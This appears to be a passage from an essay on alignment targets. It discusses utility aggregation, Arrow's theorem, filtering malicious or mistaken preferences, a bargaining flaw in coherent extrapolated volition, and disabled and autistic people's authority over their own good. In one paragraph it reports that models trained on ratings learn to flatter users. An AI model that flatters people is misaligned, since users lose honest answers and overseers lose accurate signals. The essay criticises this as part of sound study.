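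Others have suggested common units. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. Russell suggests comparing brain responses, or asking how many extra minutes in an airport lounge people would accept to get or avoid something. But a minute in a crowded lounge is not equally unpleasant for everyone, so using this unit still requires comparing people's scales. Russell suspects that these scales rarely differ by very large factors. According to Nebel, the philosopher John Broome thinks we compare two people's benefits by judging whether one counts for more than the other. That may be right, but it gives the decision back to the designer, who has to make that judgement.

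### Ninety people and ten

Suppose a landlord can scent the lobby of an office building (option A) or leave it unscented (option B). Ninety people mildly enjoy the scent and would each gain 1 unit from A. It gives the other ten migraines, and they would each lose 12. The best choice depends on how the landlord combines their preferences:

| Method | Ninety people | Ten people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
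| Majority vote | 90 votes for A | 10 votes for B | A wins |
| Adding utilities | +90 | −120 | −30, so B wins |
| Adding after stretching each scale to the same range | +90 | −10 | +80, so A wins |
| Adding utilities when the ten report a loss of 8 | +90 | −80 | +10, so A wins |

Adding utilities helps the ten because it takes account of how much they mind. Raters who train chatbots usually say only which answer they prefer, not how strongly. But adding utilities protects the ten only while their combined losses exceed everyone else's combined gains. If 130 people enjoyed the scent, A would win by 130 to 120, even though the migraines would be just as bad.

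Rescaling gives each person's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0. It puts the same limit on everyone's influence, requires no guesses about what other people feel, and caps what anyone can gain by exaggerating. It also limits the influence of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary person who feels so much more pleasure than anyone else that a utilitarian would give him everything. Russell mentions one possible response to this problem, which is to treat everyone as having the same scale even if they don't.

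Whether rescaling is fair depends on what the 12 means. Rescaling corrects a distortion if the ten merely use bigger numbers for feelings no stronger than anyone else's, but it creates one if a migraine really is twelve times as bad as the scent is pleasant. With only two options, rescaling gives each person's preference the same weight, so it amounts to a majority vote.

If a person has one very strong preference, rescaling can also make their others count for less. If a woman finds sirens a hundred times worse than anything else on the list, sirens take up nearly all of her scale and her other preferences add little to the total.

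The result can even depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose the landlord adds option C, a chemical smell that everyone hates so much that their worst option is now 24 units below their best. After rescaling, choosing A over B gives each of the ninety a gain of 1/24 and each of the ten a loss of 12/24. The total is now −30/24, so B beats A, even though nobody's feelings about A and B have changed.

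If the ten understate their loss by more than a quarter, to below 9 units each, A wrongly wins even if no one else misreports. They might understate it out of politeness, or because they have learned that complaining achieves nothing. A system that learns from behaviour could also underestimate their loss if the lobby is the only way into the building, since the ten would walk through it every day like everyone else.

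The ninety have a reason to exaggerate. If each claims a gain of 1.5 units, A wins by 135 to 120. Seth Baum cites proofs by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that, under common conditions, voting inevitably gives people reasons to misstate their preferences. Rescaling limits how far the ninety can exaggerate, but it ignores how bad the migraines are.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet three reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. The conditions are that the method respects unanimous preferences, lets no single person dictate the result, and ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

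The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, matters most here. Rankings of A and B are the same whether the ten lose 12 units or a tenth of a unit, and the condition rules out using other options to infer how much they mind. Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to numerical scores, because scores contain this missing information, and adding them on a common scale satisfies all the conditions. But Sen showed that the impossibility still holds if one person's scores can't be compared with another's. Rescaling provides a way to compare scores but violates independence, as the example with option C shows.

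### What the numbers stand for

Baum and Slavkovik argue that alignment work often relies on one kind of aggregation to avoid the difficulties of another. Value aggregation weighs the considerations for and against an option. Choice aggregation turns people's rankings into a group decision. Uncertainty aggregation averages over things the system is unsure about, including which moral theory is right.

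Kevin Baum and Slavkovik use the example of a platform deciding whether to remove the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The platform has to weigh the girl's dignity against the picture's historical importance. In their illustration, counting the considerations in favour of each choice supports keeping the picture, while letting the most important consideration decide produces a tie. The platform could poll its users instead, but then the users would have to weigh the considerations themselves. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's judgements only moves the moral question somewhere else, often where it is harder to see.

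The 12 units in the lobby are ambiguous in the same way. The landlord has no good reason to shrink them if they measure harm, but if they are votes, it makes sense to limit them so that nobody gets more than anyone else. Much of the disagreement about rescaling comes from treating the same number as both a measure of harm and a vote.

The system might also have to guess the losses. Suppose it is right about the ninety but estimates that each of the ten is equally likely to lose 12 units or 2. It will use the average, 7, and choose the scent because the gain of 90 exceeds the expected loss of 70, although the true loss is 120. A system that has mostly observed people who aren't bothered by scents is likely to make this kind of error. Russell would have it start with a wide range of guesses and learn more about each person by observation. It would also have a reason to ask the ten before choosing,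 since their answers could change the decision.

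## The view that only corrected preferences should count

A system that adds up everyone's preferences gives those based on mistakes or spite as much weight as considered ones. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore want designers to correct preferences before counting them. They disagree about which faults need correcting, and every correction reduces someone's influence on the result.

### Three faults in revealed preferences

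Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for what a person's behaviour implies she wants. Gabriel sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system does, though they are a tempting alignment target because the system can observe behaviour easily and all the time. He describes three problems with them.

People want things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction, giving far too little weight to the future, or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about other people's lives, such as whom their neighbours sleep with, and some want to see others fail or suffer. People also adapt to deprivation. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may accept conditions that a luckier person would not. A system that gives such people only what they ask for helps to keep them deprived.

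These faults need different corrections. Correcting a false belief changes only how a person pursues her aims. Excluding malice removes an aim she may hold with full knowledge of the facts. Correcting for adaptation means guessing what she would want if she had grown up with more choices, even though she may have no false beliefs and no malice.

### False beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's preferences, but Harsanyi thinks only their true preferences should count. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes these from manifest preferences, which a person's behaviour shows. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

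Suppose a man with asthma tells his home assistant to keep the windows shut because he thinks pollen causes his attacks. The real cause is mould, which grows faster in closed rooms. He has a manifest preference for closed windows but a true preference for open ones. An assistant that opens them is not imposing its designer's values on him, since he wants to breathe easily and has only chosen the wrong way to do it. Harsanyi thinks people can want what is bad for them only in the sense that what they are trying to get conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

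Nobody can observe true preferences, so a designer who aims at them has to decide how to infer, from what people do, what they would do if they were better informed and reasoned well. Gabriel also points out that correcting preferences does not remove malice. A sadist who learns more anatomy, for example, may only get better at causing pain. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim.

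Some philosophers reply that it is also irrational to pursue worthless aims. Gabriel's example is a person who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, at the expense of his health and relationships. But philosophers disagree about which aims are irrational, and the standard would be dangerous for people with unusual passions, because a life spent memorising train timetables can look as worthless as counting grass to anyone who does not share the interest.

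### A fixed minimum

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that every AI system should meet a fixed minimum, which they call a floor, whatever people prefer. The system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not break a limit to get a better result, and it should refuse if every possible answer would break one. For example, it could help write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. It also could not exaggerate how well a drug works, even if doing so would persuade a patient to take it.

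Kazeev and Phan chose these goals because developers can check them against something other than people's approval. Developers can test accuracy by scoring a model's forecasts, and competence by whether its business plan produces a business. They can test honesty by comparing the confidence a model expresses with the probabilities it calculates internally. Lawfulness here means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, so a system should not help anyone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal. Beyond these minimum requirements, Kazeev and Phan want systems to adapt to real differences in values, such as how much a person's career should depend on her family's wishes.

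Kazeev and Phan give two main reasons for rejecting pooled preferences. First, people's reactions in the moment fall short of what they say they want. People say they want honest AI systems, but raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models that learn from ratings learn to flatter. Second, AI companies publicly reject many sincere and common preferences. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and the countries where most people reject homosexuality have well over two billion adults between them. They argue that a system that reproduces each group's majority view would still be biased, with a different bias for each group.

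The floor deals with flattery better than with prejudice. Accuracy would stop a system from telling parents that hitting children does them no harm. But over 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children at home, and a state can enforce a ban on gay sex consistently. If a father in one of those jurisdictions knows the evidence and still wants advice on hitting his son, a system could provide it lawfully, honestly and competently. Kazeev and Phan leave room for separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but the floor provides no basis for treating this request as one.

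### Excluding malice

Harsanyi would exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are true preferences. He thinks our duty to help others rests on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, so his other preferences, such as those for food and good health, still count in full.

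Counting only corrected preferences is milder than excluding people. Gabriel asks whether the data from which AI systems learn values should leave out the behaviour of sociopaths or fundamentalists. Under Harsanyi's rule, nobody has to decide who belongs to such groups, because the rule includes everyone and excludes only certain preferences.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering". In *Laundering preferences*, he distinguishes input filters, which remove preferences before anyone counts them, from output filters, which forbid certain results. Most legal rights are output filters. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a home for ten people with learning disabilities. Each of the ten would gain 20 units from a home in the centre and 8 from one at the edge of town. The only opponents are neighbours who resent living near disabled people, 300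 in the centre and 100 at the edge, who would each lose 1 unit.

| Option | Residents' gain | Neighbours' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in the centre | +200 | −300 | −100 |
| Build at the edge | +80 | −100 | −20 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no filter, the town builds nothing. If the ten have a legal right to a home, the town can't refuse, but it still builds the home at the edge because of the neighbours' resentment. If the town ignores the resentment, it builds in the centre, where the ten gain most. Another reason Goodin prefers input filters is that he thinks a government disrespects people merely by counting others' wish to degrade them, even if it then decides in their favour.

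Goodin tries to justify laundering preferences by appealing to people's own preferences, so that nobody has to bring in a moral theory from outside. If a drug addict wishes he had no craving, ignoring the craving respects what he wants. People might also agree to give up their wishes about how others live, provided that others do the same. Goodin extends the argument to the sadist, who enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. The sadist would lose that pleasure if the law treated his victims as animals, so his own preference implies that the law should respect them.

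The argument about the sadist fails for anyone who simply enjoys causing pain. The mutual agreement is least reliable for small groups. Goodin admits that a majority will never need anything in return from some "persistent minorities", and that only moral principle can explain why it would tolerate rules that protect them. The majority has a selfish reason to help some disabled people but not others. It has reason to care about ramps because anyone can lose the use of their legs, but it has no similar reason to accommodate autistic people, since nobody expects to become autistic later in life.

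Applying an input filter also requires knowing why people want what they want. Goodin concedes that banning racist speech in a legislature would not stop racist bills, because their supporters could give other reasons. Similarly, if the 300 neighbours say they are worried about parking, a filter that relies on stated reasons will count all their objections. Raters who only mark which of two answers they prefer give no reason, so whoever applies the filter would have to guess their motives.

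People correct some of their own preferences when they have to decide together. Goodin cites anthropologists who watched Thai villagers vote on public works. The villagers often didn't vote as they had said they would, because during the meetings they began to give more weight to the good of the community. A developer could therefore ask people to discuss their judgements together, though a shared prejudice might survive the discussion.

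### When one per cent want others to suffer

A rule that strongly protects minorities may give power to people who want others to suffer, since they are a minority too. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) found a serious case of this problem in a version of CEV that uses bargaining.

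In this version, each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, an idea Yudkowsky took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The delegates negotiate over what the system will do, and they must bargain as if a lottery would make one of them dictator if the talks failed. This random-dictator baseline is meant to protect minorities. A group with 10% of the delegates would have a 10% chance of getting everything it wants if the talks failed, so the others have a reason to offer it something.

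Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection and restated it in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven, the best outcome, is good. For an ordinary person, heaven scores +1, nothing scores 0 and hell scores −100. If everyone outside the 1% would choose heaven, the lottery is worth this much to her:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

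So she would rather get nothing than let the lottery go ahead. The 1% can demand that the system use all the world's resources as they wish, in return for not creating hell, and her delegate should accept.

More generally, if the hostile group is a share *p* of the population and hell is *H* times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *pH* to everyone else. With a hostile group of 1% and a hell 1,000 times as bad, the lottery is worth −9.01, so the group could insist on a milder hell, nine times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg assumes that the group would take this deal, since it guarantees a lesser punishment of others instead of a small chance of the full one. He adds that a superintelligent system could always think of something worse, so even a tiny group could dominate the talks.

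One commenter on Cederborg's post doubted this would matter in practice. He thought true fanatics are rare, that people who favour eternal torture are confused and would drop the idea on reflection, and that future minds might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. Rarity alone does not solve the problem, because *H* can grow as *p* shrinks. Equal capacities for happiness and suffering would solve it, since with *H* = 1 the problem arises only if the hostile group is more than half the population. If the fanatics really are confused, correcting their beliefs would also remove their malice, but Hume's argument implies that nobody can count on correction having that effect.

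The trouble comes from the baseline, not from protecting minorities. The lottery gives every group a chance to do anything to everyone else, so a group's bargaining power depends on how much harm it would do. The lottery does little for people who need protection. For example, ten office workers get migraines from a scent that the other ninety mildly enjoy. If one of the ninety won the lottery, the ten would get migraines, but if one of the ten won, the ninety would lose only a pleasant smell. The ten therefore have almost nothing to threaten the others with, and they are the ones under pressure to make concessions. Counting their pain at full strength, or letting them block the scent, would protect them without letting them threaten anybody.

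In a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) points out that if designers drop the lottery without replacing it, a united 51% could torment the other 49%, even if it had only a slight preference for doing so. Restricting the system to actions that make nobody worse off would not work either. Cederborg argues that among billions of people, every option, including doing nothing, will be worse for someone, so the system would have no permitted option.

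His own remedy is an input filter. The system ignores any preference about another person unless the preference shows concern for that person's well-being or that person agrees to let the system count it. A fanatic who won the lottery could no longer create hell, and the worst he could do is keep everything and leave the others with nothing. The lottery would then be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 to an ordinary person. That person's delegate would refuse any offer below 0.99, so the 1% could bargain for only about 1% of the value of heaven.

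The rule gives people much less protection from well-meant preferences. A majority might want autistic people to learn to stop flapping their hands, sincerely believing that this would make them happier. The system would count that preference because it shows concern for autistic people's well-being, whether or not they agreed. Cederborg could require consent in every case, but then concern for infants and others who cannot consent would not count.

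### Who decides what counts as a fault

The main objection to correcting preferences is that whoever decides what is a fault also decides whose values count. Baum made this point about standing when he noted how much ideas of madness have changed over time, and it applies equally to filtering preferences. Kazeev and Phan mention that an AI system faithful to local opinion might have to treat same-sex attraction as an illness in some countries. A designer who shared that opinion could discard gay people's wishes as symptoms and sincerely believe she had corrected a fault.

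Harsanyi's list of faults could lead a designer to discard preferences that people have good reason to hold. He would exclude preferences that come from strong emotions which hinder rational choice. If a woman panics in noisy rooms, a designer could treat the panic as distorting her preference for quiet, when it is a good reason for that preference. He would also exclude resentment and envy. But a wheelchair user may well resent a theatre that has only steps and envy the people who can get in, and a filter that removed her resentment might also remove her complaint. Harsanyi notes that the philosopher Leonard Nelson proposed separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones but gave no clear criterion for doing so. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward, but he leaves the problem for another occasion.

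Kazeev and Phan face a similar charge, that their floor is a product of Western culture. They grant that their choice of standards belongs to a tradition, but reply that accuracy depends on reality and not on what any population prefers. This is a good defence of correcting false beliefs, because anyone can open the asthmatic man's windows for a month and count his attacks. No comparable test shows that the neighbours' resentment of disabled people should count for nothing, so someone has to make that moral judgement.

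Defenders of correction reply that some filter is unavoidable. Even a system that only observes people needs one because the same behaviour fits many sets of preferences, as Gabriel notes. A woman who says she wants to quit smoking and then lights a cigarette may want to smoke, or may want to quit and be failing. The system can't tell which without assuming something about how rational she is. Kazeev and Phan add that researchers who want AI systems to reflect many values also set limits, such as excluding hateful responses. Counting every preference is also a moral choice, since in the example of the town it leaves ten people without a home.

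This is a good reply to anyone who would count preferences exactly as they find them, but it doesn't show that any particular filter is right. Much depends on whether people can challenge the filter. Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities contest it. Goodin expects that people will often be grateful afterwards when officials override a mistaken preference, and that they can vote the officials out if they aren't. When the fault is a false belief, asking before acting is easier still. The assistant can tell the asthmatic man about the mould and ask whether he still wants the windows shut. If he does, he may care about something the designer hadn't thought of, such as street noise.

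## The view that people with atypical minds and bodies are the authorities on their own good

Many disabled and autistic activists hold that people who live with an unusual body or mind are the authorities on what is good for people like them. Anyone who corrects another person's preferences claims to know something about what is good for them that they don't know, and these activists argue that outsiders have a poor record of knowing such things about them. A sighted person who shuts her eyes for a minute learns what it is like to lose her sight suddenly, but not what it is like to have been blind for thirty years, with a job, friends and a familiar route to work.

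### Disability as a "mere difference"

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends a well-known version of this view in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it does not by itself make a person worse off, any more than being gay does. Barnes leaves intellectual and psychological disabilities aside. Her opponents hold what she calls the bad-difference view, that disability would tend to make people worse off even in a society without ableism (prejudice against disabled people and failure to accommodate them).

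Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, accepts that disability can do harm, though critics often take her to deny it. She agrees that it tends to make lives go worse at present, when it often comes with poverty, unemployment and isolation, and that some drawbacks would remain in a just society. She has limited mobility herself, and would be at a disadvantage in running or lifting in any society. She also accepts that becoming disabled can be a serious harm, and sees nothing wrong with looking for cures for people who want them. She denies only that such drawbacks are systematically connected with how well a life goes overall. Scrooge has more options than Bob Cratchit, and the swimmer Michael Phelps has more physical ability than the rest of us, but nobody concludes from this that either man is better off.

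Defenders of the harm view usually begin by arguing that disability limits a person's options. Kahane and Savulescu point out that a hearing person can learn sign language, but a deaf person cannot listen to classical music. Barnes replies that they overlook experiences only deaf people have. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman reply that most good things in life come in several forms, so a blind person, for example, can get from music what others get from painting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Disability and Well-Being*, 2026).

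This reply doesn't answer a more modest worry about security. A sighted music lover who goes deaf can still enjoy sunsets, but a blind music lover who goes deaf can enjoy neither sunsets nor symphonies. Someone with fewer ways to reach a good may also need more effort or luck to reach it. This seems a better argument than counting options, because it applies even to a blind person who is as happy as anyone else today.

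The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that if each disability were neutral, having all of them at once would be neutral too, which nobody can believe. That follows only if the effects of disabilities add together. Suppose there are five ways to enjoy beauty and any one of them is enough. Someone could then lose four without being worse off, but losing the fifth as well would leave them unable to enjoy beauty at all.

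Opponents also object that if disability is a mere difference, causing it should be permissible. Barnes argues that causing it is usually wrong anyway, because whoever disables another person interferes in her life without consent, risks her hating the result, and forces her to rebuild her habits and plans. Barnes suspects that people who still object when none of this applies are relying on the view that disability is itself harmful. Kahane and Savulescu reply in *Disability and mere difference* that it is legitimate to reject a view because its implications seem unacceptable.

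### Positions in between

The two camps are closer than their names suggest. Crawley (2022), in *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, thinks the best version of the harm view is that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without. Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo admire Barnes's *The Minority Body*, but they accept something similar in their review of it for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They mention the difficulty of adjusting to a new disability, conditions that keep getting worse, and diseases such as infantile Tay-Sachs that involve great suffering, all of which would lower disabled people's average well-being in any society.

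One middle position is that disability is neutral in itself, whatever its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a very weak claim, since almost no philosopher thinks disability as a whole is bad in itself. Few if any philosophers defend the stronger claim that, without ableism, the good and bad effects of disability would roughly cancel out for most people.

The encyclopedia identifies more common ground in "complex variation", the view that disability is good for many people, bad for many others and neutral for some, depending on the condition, the person and her circumstances. Its example is a hypothetical disability with a 40% chance of being bad for someone, a 40% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being neutral. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the average effect is zero, but a system that assumes the disability has no effect is wrong about four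 people in five.

Averages can also hide differences in risk that matter to patients. The encyclopedia describes two life-saving operations. One always leaves the patient with moderately restricted limb movement. The other does no harm in 98% of cases but causes total paralysis and severe chronic pain in the remaining 2%. The average harm might be the same, yet a cautious patient and a bold one could reasonably choose differently. So even a system with perfect data on averages would need to ask the patient which operation they prefer.

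### The neurodiversity argument

The neurodiversity movement makes a similar case about minds. It grew out of online communities of autistic people in the 1990s. Judy Singer, an Australian sociology student, used the word "neurodiversity" in a 1998 thesis, and people often credit her alone with the idea. *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity* cites archival work by Botha and colleagues, who found that many people in those communities developed the idea together.

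The argument starts from the fact that minds vary. Singer, in *Judy Singer's Official Definition of Neurodiversity*, calls this a "biological truism", since no two human nervous systems are exactly alike. The second premise is that what counts as a normal mind depends partly on society. Nick Walker, an autistic scholar, argued in 2012 that researchers should give up the "pathology paradigm", which relies on a narrow idea of normal functioning. In the "neurodiversity paradigm" she proposed instead, neurotypical people are those whom their society enables more. It follows that differing from the norm is not in itself a defect.

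Many psychiatrists and philosophers would reject the second step, because they think biology can distinguish working minds from faulty ones. Chapman (2021), a neurodivergent philosopher, examines the two leading attempts to show how. One, by Christopher Boorse, defines a dysfunction as a part of the body or mind contributing less to survival and reproduction than is statistically normal for the person's species, sex and age. But the result depends on the comparison group. A memory that is normal at eighty might be a dysfunction at thirty, and if Boorse compared autistic people only with each other, most would count as processing social signals normally. Biological facts alone do not seem to determine which groups to use.

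Jerome Wakefield instead asks whether a mental mechanism does what it evolved to do. Chapman reports the objection that the answer depends on which period of evolution one picks. There is also so little evidence about how minds evolved that researchers tend to rely on what is normal today.

These objections show that choosing a standard involves judgement, but they don't show that all standards are equally good. If every group could be compared only with itself, nobody would have a dysfunction, not even people with dementia, which Chapman agrees is a pathology.

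Chapman proposes an ecological model, which also considers what a mind contributes to a group. A trait that makes one person's life harder may help a team that needs people who think differently. This weakens the case for calling the trait a defect, but it does not easily support a person's authority over her own good. A trait that helps the team may still make her miserable, and the argument does nothing for a person with no useful talent. Singer avoids this last problem by insisting that society owes everyone a place.

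The weak version of the neurodiversity argument is that nobody should presume an unusual mind is defective. The strong version is that no form of neurodivergence is a disorder. The steps above support only the weak version. Similarly, an unusual walk is not in itself an injury, but some people walk unusually because they have a broken hip.

Some advocates defend neurodiversity by calling it natural. Fellowes objects that tooth decay seems to be natural too. Singer agrees that natural does not mean good, and notes that neurodiversity includes psychopaths and sadists. *Developmental diversity* comes close to the strong version for developmental conditions such as autism, ADHD and Tourette's syndrome. It treats them as human differences rather than disorders, though autism can still be a disability. Wakefield and his colleagues accept only a minimal version, in which mild autism can count as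 natural variation.

The strong version can conflict with people's authority over their own good. Suppose a man tells an AI system that his ADHD is ruining his life and asks about medication. A system built on the strong version might tell him that he has no disorder and that his workplace is at fault. A system built on the weak version would make no assumption either way and take his account seriously.

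### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers. The most familiar kind is testimonial injustice, wrongly giving someone's word less credit because of who she is. A doctor commits it if he believes a patient when she says she enjoys her life, but stops believing her when he notices her wheelchair. Another kind affects people who lack shared concepts for their own experience. Before anyone had coined the term "sexual harassment", women found it harder to explain what was happening to them at work.

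Chapman and Carel (2022) argue in *Neurodiversity, epistemic injustice, and the good human life* that common ideas of a good life leave out autistic ways of being happy, so others can see someone as autistic or as thriving, but not as both. For example, an autistic woman might live alone, rarely see friends and say she is happy. People who believe her may decide that she can't really be autistic, and people who accept her diagnosis may decide that she can't really be happy, so neither group learns that an autistic life can go well.

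It can be fair to doubt what disabled people say about their own well-being, since everyone sometimes misjudges her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging their accounts by the same standards as those of anyone who has gone through a major change, such as emigrating or having a child. Few people demand independent proof from an exhausted new father who says he has never been happier. Barnes separately addresses whether hardship distorts what people want.

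Barnes also cites the serious harm done when experts wrongly dismissed what gay people said about their own lives in the 1950s and what transgender people said about theirs in the 1980s. She infers that anyone who thinks the disability movement is systematically wrong about disabled lives needs very good reasons, though she does not regard activists as infallible. This puts the burden of proof on outsiders, but her argument does not specify how much evidence a designer would need to meet it.

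### What this means for an alignment target

For an alignment target, the view implies that a group's own account of its good should outweigh outsiders' guesses. This is partly a matter of measurement. Suppose a designer wants to estimate how well a disabled woman's life is going on a scale from 0 to 10. She says *s*, outsiders guess *g*, and the typical errors of the two figures are *a* and *b*. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the best weighted average is:

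estimate = (*s*/*a*² + *g*/*b*²) / (1/*a*² + 1/*b*²)

Suppose a person with an atypical mind or body rates her own well-being at 7, with a typical error of 1, and an outsider guesses 3, with a typical error of 3. The combined estimate is 6.6, which gives his guess some weight but her rating nine times as much.

The danger comes from asking more outsiders. The average of a hundred independent guesses would have a typical error of only 0.3, and if that average were also 3, the estimate would fall to about 3.3. That would be reasonable if the outsiders' mistakes cancelled out, but people who share a grim picture of disability all err in the same direction. On average, disabled people rate their lives much higher than non-disabled people expect. A large pool of raters may therefore increase a system's confidence without improving its accuracy.

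A patient knows better than her neurologist whether fewer seizures are worth a drug's drowsiness, but her authority doesn't extend to how well the drug prevents seizures, which the neurologist knows better. A group's authority over its own good also doesn't settle how to share money or space with everyone else. Cederborg's filter would let through a majority's well-meant wish that autistic people would stop flapping their hands. Under this view, autistic people can override that wish by saying that flapping makes them happy.

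### When the group disagrees

Autistic people do not all want the same things. According to the encyclopedia, many would probably welcome a cure for epilepsy, and some would support treatments that improve the cognitive skills of autistic people with greater difficulties. Many oppose therapy that aims to make their behaviour look normal. *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention* adds that parents are more likely than autistic people to want a cure, although many parents have joined the neurodiversity movement.

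In an interview, *The Neurodiversity Paradigm in Psychiatry* (Psychiatric Times, 2021), Chapman discusses autistic people who want a cure. He suggests the term "neurotype dysphoria" for the distress of someone whose identity or goals clash with how her mind works, and he leaves her to decide whether to change her self-image or her neurotype. But no medical treatment can change an autistic person's neurotype, and Chapman firmly opposes spending limited research funds on finding one because, he says, most autistic people see it as a form of eugenics. Barnes is more permissive about physical disability, since she thinks research into cures matters for those who want them.

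Chapman's position gives the majority of a group power over its minority, the kind of power the movement objects to when outsiders hold it. An AI system can often avoid this problem by treating the group's account as a default that each person can overrule. If an autistic user asks for help making eye contact, the system can help her, even if most autistic people would never ask for it.

Shared decisions are harder because they affect people who disagree. A research agency can split its budget between support services and biomedical work, but it can't both develop a prenatal test for autism and leave it undeveloped. Even if the agency defers to "the autistic community", someone still has to decide how to combine that community's conflicting views.

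### Speaking for people with higher support needs

The people who speak for a group may also differ from the rest of it. Singer says her thesis concerned only what was then called Asperger's syndrome, because she had no experience of classical autism. She blames much of the current conflict on the American Psychiatric Association, which merged the two diagnoses. *The Limits of Self-Advocacy*, published in Boston Review, argues that the movement has never properly answered doubts about whether it represents autistic people across the range of severity, and that naming a few advocates who do not speak does not resolve them. It also argues that advocates were wrong to attack the label "profound autism", since some people's dependence on others is a physical fact and not a stereotype.

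Chapman replies in the interview that social models of disability imply more support for people with complex needs. He mentions Mel Baggs, an influential advocate whom others had labelled severely autistic, and says that many non-speaking autistic writers hold similar views. But he concedes that in 2021 there were no data on what people considered severely autistic think about these questions, and he wants researchers to survey them where possible.

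Neither published writing nor surveys capture the views of people who can't write or answer questions. Suppose 70% of autistic people can answer a survey, and 80% of those who can answer oppose some treatment. Opposition in the whole group could then be anywhere from 56%, if the remaining 30% all favoured the treatment, to 86%, if they all opposed it. Surveying more people who can already answer would not narrow that range.

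This view also treats parents and carers, the obvious alternative authorities, as outsiders. Who knows best probably depends on the question. An autistic adult who finds fluorescent lights painful may understand why a non-speaking boy screams in a supermarket even if his mother does not, but his mother knows which songs calm him down. A designer who treated either of them as the authority on every question would miss something the other knows.

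### People who cannot state preferences

Some people can't give any account of their own good, even with help. A person with a profound intellectual disability may never have used language, and a person in a coma can't use it now. The philosopher Eva Kittay worries that the disability movement leaves out intellectually disabled people because it relies on ideals such as rational choice. If a person's standing depended on describing their own good, people who can't do so would have no standing.

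Article 12 of the United Nations disability convention of 2006 gives disabled people legal capacity, the power to make decisions that the law recognises, on an equal basis with others. States must help them to use it and must respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention added that if serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, those acting for her must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of her "best interests".

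The two standards can lead to different decisions. Suppose a woman who has never spoken lives in a care home, and the staff are deciding whether to move her to a quieter room with no view. Under a best-interests test, they ask what would be good for her, and might choose the quiet room because it would improve her sleep. Under the committee's standard, they ask what she would choose. She remains the authority on her own good, and her behaviour serves as evidence in place of testimony. If she turns towards the window every morning and cries when someone closes the curtains, she should probably stay.

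Critics object that will and preferences can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, meaning her lasting commitments, from what she prefers at the moment. A woman with psychosis may refuse food because she believes it is poisoned, although she has always wanted to live. The standard has no rule for which should take priority. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's strict reading could deprive people with severe mental illness of treatment they need. When Canada and Australia joined the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow others to decide on a person's behalf in some circumstances.

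A further objection is that a person may have no preference to interpret. A man who has never understood what surgery is has no preference about having his appendix removed. His relatives can infer from his dislike of pain and enjoyment of his days that he would want the operation, but nearly anyone deciding in his best interests would reach the same conclusion. Defenders can reply that the standard still makes a difference wherever the person has shown likes and dislikes. They can also point out that, in the past, officials used judgements about disabled people's good to justify sterilising them and locking them in institutions.

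Either way, someone has to interpret what the person wants, and a carer or an AI system can mistake their own expectations for the person's wishes. Staff can check some interpretations. If they think the woman values the view, they can let her spend a week in each room and see where she is calmer. An AI system that tracked her reactions might detect patterns that busy staff miss. Nobody can try out an irreversible operation this way, so the interpreter has the most power over decisions where mistakes are hardest to discover.

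## The view that values should not be merged into one target

Some researchers reject a single merged target because, if people know best what is good for them, averaging their answers throws away much of what they know. One group wants AI systems to behave differently for different people, which is called pluralistic alignment. Another wants systems to follow principles that everyone can accept even though they disagree about how to live. Behaving differently for each person works when a chatbot suggests recipes, but not when a city times a traffic light, because everyone on the road shares it.

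### Three kinds of pluralism

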